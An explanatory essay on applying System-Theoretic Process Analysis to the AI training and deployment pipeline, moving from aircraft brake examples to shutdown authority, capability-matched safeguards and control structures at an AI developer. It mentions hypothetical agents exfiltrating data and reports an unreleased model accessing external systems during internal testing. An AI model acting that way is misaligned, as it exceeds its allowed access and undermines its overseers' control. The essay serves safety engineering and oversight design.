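# System-theoretic hazard analysis of the AI training and deployment pipeline

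## STPA and the view of accidents as failures of control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out how a system could cause harm, ideally before they build it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it from her theory of accidents, Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). Under STAMP, an accident is a failure of control, meaning that somebody or something was supposed to keep a system within safe limits and did not. Engineers have used STPA on aircraft, spacecraft, cars and nuclear plants. It also interests people who work on AI safety, because the system under analysis can include the people and organisations that build and run a machine. For an AI developer, that means the whole pipeline for gathering data and then training, testing, releasing and monitoring a model.

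### Why Leveson wanted a new theory of accidents

Leveson was reacting to the view of an accident as a chain of failures, which two older methods share. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists how each part of a design could fail and follows the effects upward. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from an unwanted event and works back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives a bursting tank as a typical chain: moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank ruptures under pressure, and fragments injure people nearby. Engineers can break such a chain with a barrier or a stronger part, and they can calculate its overall probability if they know how likely each event is.

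That arithmetic depends on each part operating independently, behaving in the system as it does on the test bench, and staying out of feedback loops. It also depends on interactions being simple enough to examine pairwise. Leveson and Thomas accept that the electromechanical systems of the past came close enough to meeting these conditions, but software does not. It does not wear out, and when it contributes to an accident, it has usually done what its developers intended. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson attributes most software-related losses to errors in the requirements, made when engineers misunderstood what the software had to do or overlooked a state the system could get into.

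The Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999, is the standard example. The lander needed its descent engines until touchdown and had to cut them immediately afterwards, so it carried sensors in its legs to detect the landing. When the legs unfolded during the descent they shook, the sensors registered the shaking, and the software treated the signal as a landing and shut the engines down about 40 metres above the surface. The sensors were within their specification and the software met its requirements. Nobody had written a requirement to ignore the jolt of the unfolding legs. Leveson and Thomas suggest a reason: the software was not supposed to be running at that point, but its engineers had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor. (The lander sent back no data during its descent, so NASA's investigators could name this only as the most probable cause.)

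A more everyday example comes from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Cars on a ferry move this way, so the device disabled all the rental cars on board. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

An FMEA of the anti-theft device would list the ways it could break, and this was not one of them. A fault tree could include "software cuts the engines in flight", but only if the analyst had already thought of it. Thomas (2025) says in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* that the lander's safety assessment relied on failure-based methods and overlooked the missing requirement. In his illustration of how that can happen, the software accepts a landing only when three sensors agree. An analyst may reason that only a triple sensor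 failure could make it wrongly detect a landing, and put the odds at one in a billion. That figure could be right and the lander would still crash. Comparative tests are needed to establish how often the older methods miss such problems, and the Handbook's claim that STPA did better in all of them comes from STPA's own developers.

### Safety as a control problem

STAMP starts from the systems-theory idea of an emergent property, which arises from the interaction of the parts and which no part has by itself. Safe separation between aircraft is such a property. If every airline flew when and where it liked, they might all try to land in Chicago at five in the afternoon. Air traffic control exists to prevent this. It enforces what Leveson calls a safety constraint, a condition the system must meet to stay out of danger. Accidents happen when the interactions in a system violate its constraints,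 and component failure is one of several ways this can happen. Leveson defines risk by how strongly the controls enforce the constraints, whereas the older approach defines it by the probability and severity of failures.

"Control" here includes mechanical interlocks, maintenance procedures, regulators, and even insurance. Leveson's account of the explosion at the Texas City refinery includes inoperative alarms, a blowout drum that was too small, a control board that gave the operators inaccurate information, trailers too close to hazardous equipment, deferred maintenance, and a culture that discouraged staff from reporting safety problems to their superiors. Few of these causes were random breakdowns, and an analysis that can represent only parts and their failures would leave out the role of managers.

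STAMP is a theory, and several methods are based on it. Analysts use STPA to anticipate accidents, CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) to investigate past ones, and STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) to look for gaps in an early written description of a system.

All of them work with feedback loops. A *controller* is a person, team or program that directs a process or another controller through *control actions*, such as commands, settings or approvals. The controller receives information about the process as *feedback* and uses it to maintain a *process model*, its picture of the process's state. A person's process model is a mental model, while a program's may be only the values of a few variables. In the STPA literature, both are described as what the controller "believes". The controller bases its decisions on this model, so even a competent controller can do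 something dangerous if its model is wrong.

The Handbook illustrates the effect of missing feedback with a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose rudder pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose that pilots feel as an aircraft stops, so they braked longer and harder than necessary. Changing the software was a better remedy than fitting stronger pedals, which would have hidden the problem.

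A *control structure* is a map of such loops, with the highest authority at the top, control actions running down and feedback running up. One box can be both controller and controlled, as an autopilot is when it directs the aircraft and takes commands from the pilots. An arrow means only that a channel for commands or reports exists or will exist; the later analysis examines whether anybody obeys the commands or sends the reports. Drawing the map can expose problems before that analysis, such as a controller that lacks the feedback to choose safely, or two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same equipment and have no way to notice the conflict.

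### The four steps, applied to an aircraft's brakes

STPA has four steps: define the losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify the unsafe control actions, and build loss scenarios. The Handbook's running example is the wheel brakes of an aircraft.

Analysts begin by identifying what they want to prevent. A *loss* is any outcome that the stakeholders regard as unacceptable, such as deaths, a wrecked aircraft, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive information. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. Leveson and Thomas separate the two because designers control the system but have little control over its surroundings. For example, the engineers of a nuclear plant can control whether it releases radioactive material but not which way the wind blows, so the release is the hazard.

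One hazard for the aircraft, H-4 in the Handbook, is that it comes too close to other objects on the ground. The Handbook links this hazard to loss of life and damage to the aircraft, among other losses. Analysts can divide a hazard into more specific ones. H-4.1 is insufficient deceleration on landing, after a rejected takeoff or while taxiing. H-4.3 is deceleration during takeoff after V1, the speed beyond which the crew can't safely abandon the takeoff. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint. For H-4.1, the constraint is that the aircraft must slow down within a certain number of seconds of landing, and at no less than a certain rate; the Handbook leaves both figures open. Listing "brake failure" as a hazard at this stage would be a mistake, because it is one possible cause of the hazard, and an analyst who starts from particular causes will easily overlook others.

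The next step is to draw the control structure. The flight crew is at the top, the Brake System Control Unit (BSCU) is below it, and the wheel brakes are at the bottom. The BSCU is a computer with a function called Autobrake that can apply the brakes by itself. The crew can arm the BSCU, disarm it, switch it off, or bypass it and brake manually. Autobrake is responsible for braking on landing, so its process model must include whether the aircraft has landed. It needs a signal for that, which the Handbook proposes to take from switches that detect weight on the wheels. An analyst who works in this order, from responsibility to process model to feedback, can notice that a signal is missing before anybody has chosen a sensor. The first version of the control structure can be very incomplete, with only one controller, one control action and one process.

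In the third step the analysts take each control action and look for the circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. The result is a list of *unsafe control actions* (UCAs). A control action can be unsafe in four ways, which the Brake command illustrates:

| How the action is unsafe | Example for Autobrake | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not provide it | No Brake command during the landing roll, with the BSCU armed (UCA-1) | H-4.1 |
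| The controller provides it | Brake command during a normal takeoff (UCA-2) | H-4.3 |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | Brake command too long after touchdown (UCA-3) | H-4.1 |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Brake command ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed (UCA-4) | H-4.1 |

Leveson and Thomas call these four types provably complete. A command of the wrong strength or direction, such as braking on one side only, falls under the second row.

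A well-formed UCA has five parts. In UCA-1 they are the controller (Autobrake), the type (does not provide), the control action (Brake), the context (during the landing roll, with the BSCU armed) and the link to a hazard (H-4.1). The context takes the most thought, because whether a brake command is dangerous depends on when it comes. Engineers would not include a command that was always dangerous. The context must also describe the actual state of the aircraft. "Autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff" is a proper UCA, but "Autobrake brakes when it wrongly treats the aircraft as landing" includes a cause, which belongs in the fourth step.

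A UCA stays on the list even if the design has a safeguard against it elsewhere. The pilots could brake by hand if Autobrake did nothing, but UCA-1 stays because STPA is a worst-case analysis and the safeguard may fail or come too late. The list therefore does not show how likely each UCA is. Each UCA can be inverted into a constraint on one controller, so the list provides a first set of requirements. For example, UCA-1 becomes the requirement that Autobrake must give the Brake command during the landing roll whenever the BSCU is armed.

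### Loss scenarios

To act on that requirement, an engineer needs to know why Autobrake might violate it. The fourth step identifies the reasons as *loss scenarios*. The Handbook divides these into scenarios that explain why a controller would issue an unsafe control action and scenarios that explain why a correct control action would not take effect. Thomas splits each group in two and gives each of the four resulting classes a fixed wording.

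Sometimes the controller has correct feedback and still makes an unsafe decision. For example, a crew may see a warning that the BSCU is faulty but leave it switched on because the operating procedures don't include an instruction to switch it off. Similarly, the wheel speed signal may briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid function is working, so that the autobrake program registers that the aircraft has stopped and does not brake. The Handbook classifies this as correct feedback that the controller misinterprets, though a reading of zero from a moving aircraft could equally be called bad feedback.

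Bad feedback is a separate class of scenario. Suppose the aircraft is rolling down the runway, but Autobrake has received no touchdown signal, so its process model still has the aircraft in the air. A sensor may have failed, the wheels may be sliding on a wet runway and turning too slowly, a crosswind landing may have produced conflicting signals, or a filter may be delaying the reading. Something similar happened in Moscow in 2012. A Tupolev airliner touched down softly in a crosswind, and the weight switches did not activate, so the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, would not deploy. The pilots assumed they would deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop more quickly. The aircraft accelerated instead and hit a highway embankment.

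In the other two classes, the controller makes the correct decision. In one, the fault lies on the path between controller and process. For example, Autobrake sends the Brake command, but a wiring error keeps it from reaching the actuator, or the actuator responds too slowly. In the other, the command arrives but the process does not respond as it should, because the hydraulic pressure is too low or an earlier command has put the brakes into an alternate mode that bypasses the BSCU.

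The fixed wording helps the analyst find the right question. Thomas demonstrates this with the Mars Polar Lander, using a scenario in which the touchdown sensor indicates a landing while the lander is still in the air, although nothing has broken. A working sensor does that only when vibration exceeds its threshold, so the analyst asks what could shake the legs in mid-air. The analyst may not know, but an engineer who knows the lander can answer that the legs unfold during the descent, or that the parachute opens. Thomas reports that in one real project the experts needed less than 15 minutes to answer a set of such questions. He also says that the formal version takes longer to teach, and that it has revealed overlooked scenarios in every application so far. Most of the applications he lists are MIT theses or joint projects with MIT, so this is not yet independent evidence.

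The scenarios lead to more specific requirements. For the lander, Thomas suggests that the software could ignore touchdown signals before a certain point in the descent, filter out very short ones, or use the radar altimeter as a second indication. The same reasoning about the wet runway would produce a requirement such as *Autobrake must recognise a landing even when the wheels are turning too slowly to indicate one.* An engineer can trace this requirement back through the scenario to UCA-1, then to H-4.1, and finally to the loss of life that the analysis is meant to prevent. Thomas argues that such requirements look obvious once the scenario has been identified but are easy to miss among a thousand pages of design documents. The lander's software lacked a requirement of this kind.

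### From a 2004 paper to an industry standard

Leveson introduced STAMP in a 2004 paper, *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, and set it out at full length in her 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World*. The 2018 Handbook omits most of the theory and explains the procedure for people analysing real projects. SAE International, an engineering standards body, later published formal guidance in *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023), a revision of a document it first issued in 2022.

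The recommended practices explain how to do an analysis, while SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (J3307, March 2025) specifies what an analysis must contain. In *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard*, Vernacchia (2025), who chaired the task force, describes five years of work by practitioners from more than 47 companies. The standard sets out the objectives, activities and required documents for every sub-step. A government can therefore write STPA into a contract and check that all the pieces are there, although a complete set of documents does not prove that the analysts drew the right control structure. The standard also covers organisational processes and the work of regulators, and SAE International gives Google Maps as an example in which the controlled process is a virtual map made only of data.

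## The objection that networks are unpredictable, and the reply

One objection is that hazard analysis must wait until there is a neural network to test. An engineer who analyses an aircraft's Autobrake function knows what it is for and that it can send only one command, so the engineer has to find out when that command would be dangerous. A developer about to train a large network knows much less, because training adjusts the network's internal numbers until it performs well, and nobody writes down in advance everything the finished network will be able to do.

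### The objection

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. The hazards of a neural network are its harmful behaviours.
2. Nobody can know those behaviours before training.
3. A hazard analysis before training therefore has nothing to analyse.

This objection is a reconstruction, and nobody seems to have published it in quite this form. Its claim about unpredictability has good authority behind it, however. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, writes that the design of a machine-learning model determines "only how it learns, but not what it will learn". She is criticising the assumption that engineers can establish what a system will do from how they design and build it. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, agree that developers have control over the data and the design choices "but not over what a model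 learns". These writers all want more hazard analysis of AI systems, and none of them draws the objector's conclusion. Khlaaf lists STPA among the techniques that developers need.

Some company practice also fits the objection. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes risk assessment for models the company has already deployed externally and, for certain risks, internally. That scope may follow from the laws the document refers to, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI thinks about analysis before deployment.

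An objector can add that worst-case analysis also requires some knowledge of what a system can do. A brake computer can brake at the wrong moment or fail to brake, and the hydraulics limit how hard it brakes. There is no such list for a model that writes and runs code, so its worst case is not clearly defined. Khlaaf adds that the number of possible uses has made it "intractable" to evaluate the risks of general-purpose models. Rismani and colleagues concede that engineers have traditionally applied STPA to systems with fixed capabilities, whereas retraining or an update can take an AI system beyond its existing safeguards.

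### The reply

A defender of STPA can accept that nobody can predict the network but deny that its hazards are its behaviours. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system, judged under worst-case conditions. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) points out that this definition confines hazards to states "the system should never be in", which gives designers more freedom to remove them. One such state is "nobody can stop this training run". An analyst can check whether this is true of a company on a given day without needing a trained network.

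Some notation helps here, although it is not used in the STPA literature. Let *s* be the state of the system, including its access, its safeguards and who has authority over it. Let *B* be the set of behaviours that nobody has yet ruled out for the network, and let *b* be any behaviour in *B*.

| Task | Question |
|---|---|
| Predicting the network | Which *b* in *B* will occur? |
| Analysing the hazard | Is there any *b* in *B* that would turn *s* into a loss? |

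A state is hazardous if *B* contains even one suitable *b*, whether or not the analyst thinks it likely. Later test results shrink *B*, which may make a hazardous state acceptable but cannot make an acceptable state hazardous. An analysis done before training is therefore cautious, as long as *B* includes everything the network might do.

This treats the network's behaviour as one of the worst-case conditions, like the wind outside the plant in the *STPA Handbook*'s nuclear example. Although the network is part of the developer's own system, this is justified because developers have little more control over what it learns than the plant's engineers have over the wind. On this basis, Rismani and colleagues drew their system boundaries around the development and use processes instead of around the model. For a text-to-image generator, they drew one boundary around the making and sharing of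 a particular storyboard, where people could still prevent harm by changing the prompt, applying a safety filter or deciding not to publish.

At least one published analysis lists a behaviour as a hazard. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examines a scenario in which an AI agent of unknown trustworthiness runs experiments inside an AI company. The first hazard it lists is that the agent transmits sensitive data to outsiders, which is a harmful behaviour in the objector's sense. Mylius could list it without predicting whether the agent would do it, because he started from a threat model, an account of what such an agent might attempt. Naming a harmful behaviour is much easier than predicting it, so even an analyst who accepts that hazards are behaviours can do useful work before training.

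### Who made the case for analysing the whole system

Leveson's 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World* has a section on applying STPA to organisations, followed by a study of how the painkiller Vioxx was approved and later withdrawn. Drugs are a fair comparison to neural networks because drug makers cannot fully predict a drug's effects either.

Dobbe applied the book's lessons to AI. One of his examples is software that predicts where crime will occur. Researchers have proposed technical corrections to make such predictions fair, but police who already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily will keep making more arrests there, and the arrest records may train the next model. A designer can see this loop before training anything by asking where the data come from and who acts on the predictions. Dobbe also repeats advice from his earlier work with Deborah Raji to expect the model to fail and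 to examine the safeguards meant to take over when it does.

To limit the range of situations that an analyst must consider, Khlaaf borrowed the *operational design domain* from automated driving, where it means the conditions in which a vehicle should work properly. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or a storm. She argues that developers should likewise assess a general-purpose model separately for each intended use, since nobody can assess it for every conceivable task at once.

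Mylius then applied all four steps of STPA to the research agent. One unsafe control action he identified is the safeguards team delaying shutdown after the agent tries to send data out. A possible cause he lists is that security staff lack the authority to overrule research managers with a deadline. He reached that finding without using any knowledge of the agent's inner workings. In the same year, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the *International AI Safety Report*, contrasted the prevailing technical view of AI safety with Leveson's approach.

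Most of this work is meant to show that studying the model alone is not enough. The reply depends on a stronger claim, that an analyst can do useful work before the model exists. Rismani and colleagues come closest to demonstrating this. They looked at data collection and model development as well as use, and two of their three cases, a sepsis warning system for premature infants and an automatic insulin dosing system, were still in development. Mylius deliberately left out everything before deployment. A case in which the network does not yet exist is therefore worth working through.

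### A training run that nobody can stop

Suppose a developer plans a reinforcement learning run in which a model attempts tasks and a training program reinforces whatever scores well. The tasks involve writing and running code on machines that have an open internet connection, because that was the easiest way to set them up. The run will last all weekend, and nobody on duty has the authority to cancel it.

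The company wants to avoid two losses: a leak of its own code and damage to other people's computers. A candidate hazard is that *a training run can reach outside systems while nobody has the authority to stop it*. To test it, the analyst looks for a behaviour that would turn this state into a loss. Two examples are a short program that copies a file to an outside server and one that floods a stranger's website with requests. Nothing known about the future model rules out either program, and the network settings would block neither. The state is hazardous even if the finished model never does either of these things.

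The next step is to find the unsafe control actions (UCAs). One involves the research lead's Start command: *The research lead starts the training run while it has open outside access and nobody has the authority to stop it.* This has the five parts a UCA needs, including a context that the research lead could check.

There should also be a UCA for a missing Stop command, but the analyst cannot finish writing it because a UCA begins with the name of a controller, and nobody in this company is responsible for issuing that command. This gap is itself a finding, and real companies may have it too. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to reconstruct how a generic AI developer governs its internal use of models. The documents described a power to pause, restrict or reroute a model but did not identify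 who holds it. Carlucci and colleagues note that companies may have assigned the power internally without disclosing it.

Inverting the hazard gives a constraint: *A training run may start only if it has no more outside access than its tasks require and a named person on duty can stop it.* An engineer can check this on Friday afternoon from the network settings and the duty roster. The loss scenarios would then add detail, for example that the person on duty may have the authority to stop the run but receive the alert after the file has gone. A Stop command does little good when a single message can cause the loss, so the limit on access matters more here.

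The analyst did need to know that the network would write code and that a machine would run it, but both facts are available from the design, before any training. The sepsis warning system is a linear regression model that estimates how likely an infection is, so this hazard would not arise from its output.

### Is every training run hazardous?

A critic might say that the example was too easy. If nobody has ruled anything out, *B* contains every behaviour, and almost any state can lead to a loss under some behaviour. The method would then be useless, because it would give the same answer for every training run: the run is hazardous, and the only constraint is never to train a model.

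One answer is that the state *s* still makes a difference, because a machine with no outside connection cannot send a file out, whatever the network has learned. STPA also allows for the harm done by too much caution. Mylius includes lost research productivity among the company's losses, so a permanent ban on training would avoid some losses but guarantee that one. His unsafe control actions also include shutting the agent down when no data has leaked.

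This answer becomes weaker as networks become more capable. A network that is good at finding software flaws might find one in the barrier around it, so a barrier that is adequate for one network could fail for a more capable one. Whether the state is hazardous would then depend on the network's capability, which nobody knows in advance.

The way out is to write a constraint that includes capability as a variable. Carlucci and colleagues provide one for AI coding agents that a company uses internally. Their hazard H-4 (unrelated to the aircraft hazard with the same number) reads: "Safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy level of the deployed model". They derive two constraints that matter here:

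- **SC-4a:** Safeguards and oversight must at all times match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy.
- **SC-4b:** If the model's capabilities or autonomy exceed what the safeguards can handle, the system must detect the mismatch and either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover.

In simplified form, SC-4a requires *c* ≤ *g*, where *c* is the model's measured capability and *g* is the highest capability that its safeguards can handle. When *c* > *g*, SC-4b requires the developer to raise *g* or narrow the model's scope. A developer can set both constraints before training, while *c* is still unknown, just as an engineer can set a weight limit for a bridge without knowing which lorries will arrive. The constraints are not trivial, because some runs will satisfy them and others will not. Extending them from deployed agents to training runs is a natural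 further step, since a model can gain capabilities during a run.

Carlucci and colleagues describe one way H-4 can arise. A company upgrades its coding agent but keeps the monitoring settings that suited the old one. The analyst doesn't need to know how the new model will behave to see that somebody must recheck the monitoring, only that an upgrade is coming.

Dobbe draws a similar conclusion from a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot did not brake for a trailer crossing the highway. He argues that the designers should either ensure that the vision system can detect such predictable obstacles or restrict its use to situations where its errors cannot lead to a hazard.

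Until somebody measures *c*, the cautious course is to assume that it is high. OpenAI adopted a version of this policy in December 2025, when it began to plan on the assumption that new models could pose a "high" risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*, Bloomberg). Its conduct in August 2026 resembled SC-4b. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, though only after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal testing.

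Mylius notes that AI companies' safety frameworks already rely on if-then commitments of this general form, under which a company takes certain protective measures once a model reaches a certain capability. An analyst using STPA would also ask who measures the capability, who compares it with the safeguards, and who has the authority to restrict the model. In the documents that Carlucci and colleagues studied, a named executive team could authorise temporary internal deployment before an audit was complete, but no named controller had the corresponding authority to reduce deployment.

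The constraints still leave the developer with a difficult judgement. Carlucci and colleagues do not provide a common scale for safeguards and capabilities, so an expert has to decide whether a particular barrier will hold against any model below a particular capability level. This is also a prediction, but it covers a whole class of networks and needs only an upper limit on what they can do. Worst-case reasoning therefore reduces the need for prediction but does not remove it, and the objector is right about that. The judgement is harder still if the measurements are unreliable or if an AI system acts back on those who are supposed to control it, as *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay that shares its title with Leveson's book, warns.

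### No guarantee of safety and no probabilities

A training run could satisfy every constraint in this section and still produce a model that gives its users dangerous medical advice. Developers have to test the model to find such a failure. For this reason, Carlucci and colleagues present their methods as a complement to model-focused evaluation. Objectors are right that hazard analysis before training is incomplete, but developers can still learn from it.

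The analysis also does not indicate how likely a loss is. It treats a behaviour that would occur in one run out of ten the same as one that would occur in one out of ten million. Carlucci and colleagues argue that the usual calculation, which combines the probabilities of the steps in a scenario, does not work for loss of control over AI. There is no established way to divide the scenarios into steps, no catastrophic case has yet occurred from which to estimate a rate, and tests of how models tend to behave are still too immature. Mylius similarly defends qualitative expert judgement because data are sparse and the potential harm is severe.

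This is a real limitation for a manager who has found several hazards and can fix only some of them this month. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards because estimates based only on public information would look more precise than they are. They leave the ranking to analysts inside AI companies, who can consult incident histories, monitoring volumes and records of how much code the reviewers actually check.

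## Mapping who controls what at an AI developer

In the weekend training run example, the analyst tried to write down who would give the Stop command and found that nobody could. To do the same for every important decision at an AI company, an analyst needs a control structure for the whole company, showing which commands each person or program can give and what information they have when they decide. An organisation chart is a poor substitute because it shows who reports to whom, but not who can remove a dataset or cancel a run, and it leaves out software.

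Consider an invented developer that trains a large language model and sells access to it. Five groups of staff make most of the decisions:

- The **data team** chooses what the model learns from.
- The **compute allocators** decide which projects may use the company's chips, and for how long.
- The **training team** sets up and runs the training.
- The **release board**, a committee of senior staff, decides who may use a finished model, including the company's own employees.
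- The **monitoring team** watches what the model does once people are using it.

These groups are below the company's directors and above programs that act without a person approving each action, such as a filter that discards unsuitable training documents.

### Losses and a boundary

The analyst first decides which losses matter. Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), a set of guidelines by Rismani and colleagues for using STPA on machine-learning systems, gives practical rules for this. The analyst identifies the people who have a stake in the system and what they value, then looks for three kinds of loss. Safety-critical losses are the traditional ones, such as death, injury and property damage. Performance-related losses, such as lost money and reputation, result when a system works badly. Sociotechnical losses include loss of privacy or justice. PHASE suggests four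 to six losses in all and no more than ten.

The list of losses depends heavily on who the stakeholders are. Carlucci and colleagues treated a developer and its executives as the stakeholders and identified six losses: proprietary information, the integrity of the company's ethical and safety policies, reputation, revenue, legal standing, and human control over its infrastructure and code. They put deaths on a separate level, where society is the stakeholder, because they think mixing the levels would make the analysis too diffuse to produce usable requirements. This limit is sensible for a study of coding agents inside a company, but a developer that adopted the list unchanged could record harm to outsiders only where it also harmed the company.

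The invented developer therefore lists four losses: death or injury, damage to other people's computers, a leak of the model or of personal data, and the loss of useful research and services. The last is included so that the analysts can't solve every problem by shutting the company down.

It is less obvious whether "loss of control over the model" belongs on the list. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) found that some writers regard it as a harm in itself, but more regard only its consequences as harms. Carlucci and colleagues count a version of it as a loss. For the invented developer, it is simpler to treat it as a hazard because the harms it could cause are already on the list.

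The analyst also has to draw a boundary around the system. In PHASE, the choice depends on which parts the designers have some control over, how much the analyst knows about each part, and what the analysis is for. Carlucci and colleagues drew theirs around the developer as an organisation, and the same boundary suits the invented company. Customers are outside it, so the analyst has to treat whatever they do with the model as part of the worst-case surroundings. An analyst working for a government might draw the boundary differently. Barrett and colleagues sketch a control structure in which managers, executives, regulators and the legal system form successive layers above the people who operate an AI system.

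After defining the losses and the system boundary, the analyst can look for hazards by asking what state of the system would lead to each loss, given what the system is meant to produce. For example, data processing is meant to produce a training dataset. If the loss is a loss of privacy, one hazard is a dataset that still identifies people. Rismani and colleagues recommend starting with two to six hazards.

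### Pairing commands with feedback

To draw the control structure, the analyst lists the people and programs inside the boundary, writes down what each is responsible for, and works out which of them can constrain which others. A constraint is the test of a control action. If two teams merely exchange information, the analyst draws a sideways arrow between them, because neither controls the other. Rismani and colleagues advise keeping the first diagram to three or four controllers and controlled processes, with four or five control actions. The invented developer needs slightly more:

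| Controller | Control actions | What it directs | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | Set limits on risk; appoint the release board | Release board | Quarterly report |
| Release board | Approve, restrict or withdraw a release | Model in use | Test results before release; incident reports afterwards |
| Compute allocators | Grant, cap or withdraw computing time | Training team | Hours used by each project |
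| Data team | Accept, reject or remove a source; set the data filter's threshold | Training dataset | Share of documents the data filter discards |
| Training team | Start, change or stop a run | Training run | Test scores and error logs |
| Monitoring team | Suspend a user's access | Use of the model | Sessions that a monitoring program flags |
| Output filter | Block an answer | Model's answers | Text of the request and the answer |

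The last column deserves the most attention. PHASE includes four conditions that a controller, such as the training team, must meet. The team needs a *goal*, such as keeping each run within its permitted access, and an *action* that serves the goal, which in this case is the Stop command. It must be able to *observe* the process in time to act. It also needs a sound *model* of the process, including what a run could do with an internet connection and how quickly a Stop command takes effect.

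The training team fails the third condition. Test scores and error logs show whether the model is learning and whether the program has crashed, but not whether the run is sending files to an outside server. The team could therefore have full authority to stop the run and not know that it should. An analyst can see this gap in the table before the company has trained anything, and the company can fix it by adding a signal for such transfers.

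Whether the compute allocators have the same problem depends on their responsibilities. If their only job is to share out the chips fairly, they may only need to know how many hours each project used. If the company also expects them to keep unapproved runs off its machines, they need to know what each run is for.

### Three AI systems and nine control structures

Rismani and colleagues developed PHASE by applying STPA to three AI systems, which they chose because the systems learn in different ways and leave different amounts of control to people.

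A Dutch hospital runs the sepsis warning software in "shadow mode", which means it produces estimates but clinicians do not use them for diagnosis. Canadian researchers are developing the insulin dosing system, a reinforcement learning algorithm for an artificial pancreas, which would deliver insulin automatically without anyone approving each dose. The text-to-image generators are public demos that some artists use for storyboards.

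Rismani led the analyses and gathered information differently for each. For the sepsis software, the main source was a published paper, supplemented by conversations with the developers. For the insulin system, Rismani met regularly with two reinforcement learning researchers over several months. The text-to-image case involved eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, drawn from developers of these generators and artists who use them. Rismani then checked the hazards against the literature and with experts, and the co-authors reviewed the results.

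Each system had three boundaries and a control diagram for each, making nine diagrams. The three text-to-image scopes follow the development pipeline, and each took about 10 to 12 hours to analyse:

| Scope | Human controllers | Automated controllers | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing the training data | Responsible machine-learning team, product team | Data filter | 22 |
| Integrating the model into a public demo | The same two teams | Prompt classifier, image model, image classifier | 16 |
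| Using the demo to make a video | Client, filmmaker, viewer | The demo, the finished video | 9 |

Separate scopes are useful because a product has different hazards at each stage. During data preparation, the responsible machine-learning team may send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. In the public demo, the product team receives no feedback from the classifier that checks finished images, so it may not learn that the classifier is blocking harmless images. Testing the image model alone would not reveal either problem.

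The scope covering use is less impressive. One of its findings, that a client who gives a filmmaker vague instructions may get the wrong video, is obvious without STPA. It also counts the finished video as a controller, which stretches the idea of control a long way.

For the text-to-image diagrams, Rismani and colleagues took the data-processing steps from public documentation for one image model, Parti, and assumed how the two teams divide the work. The diagrams do not describe any particular company, so they are evidence that an analyst can draw a plausible control structure for an AI pipeline, but weaker evidence of how real developers organise theirs.

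Barrett and colleagues cite Ayvali (2025) as another demonstration of STPA during AI development. They sketch a different control system for each phase of a model's life, but analyse only the phase in which people operate it.

### What Rismani and colleagues changed for AI

Rismani and colleagues concluded that the four steps of STPA work for AI systems but need some adaptation. The team had to widen the list of losses and allow for components that change roles, of which the sepsis software is the clearest example.

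If physicians are free to ignore an AI system's alarms, they are at the top of the control diagram and an alarm is feedback. If the hospital requires them to act on the alarms, the system moves above them and the same alarm becomes a control action. This change in policy also changes the hazards, even though the software is identical, because a false alarm is more dangerous when a physician must act on it than when the physician may overrule it.

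The same thing can happen at the invented developer. A testing program's risk score for a new model is feedback if the release board only considers it, but if company policy blocks every release above a certain score, the program has become a controller. The analyst must then ask who can overrule the program and how it could be wrong.

Rismani and colleagues also sorted the unsafe control actions into three groups: malfunctions, poor design or misuse, and poor coordination between teams. In their example of poor coordination, model developers receive incomplete safety requirements or have too little time to meet them. Under the *STPA Handbook*'s rules, this is a cause of an unsafe control action and belongs in the fourth step with the other loss scenarios. The insulin case is similarly loose in listing "monitor glucose level" as a control action, although a glucose reading would normally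 be feedback.

These small faults matter for a team that wants to follow the guidelines. An analyst who records a missed deadline as the unsafe action may never examine the command that the deadline affected. Rismani and colleagues refined PHASE after trying it with students on a graduate course, which is some evidence that newcomers can follow it. None of their cases involved an AI agent.

The adaptations also differ in how specific they are to AI. The Handbook already allows any loss that stakeholders care about, and the autopilot in its example both controls and is controlled. A system whose abilities grow after the analysis is finished is a problem more specific to AI. Rismani and colleagues recommend updating the analysis as the product changes, especially when the control structure changes.

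### Reconstructing a developer from public documents

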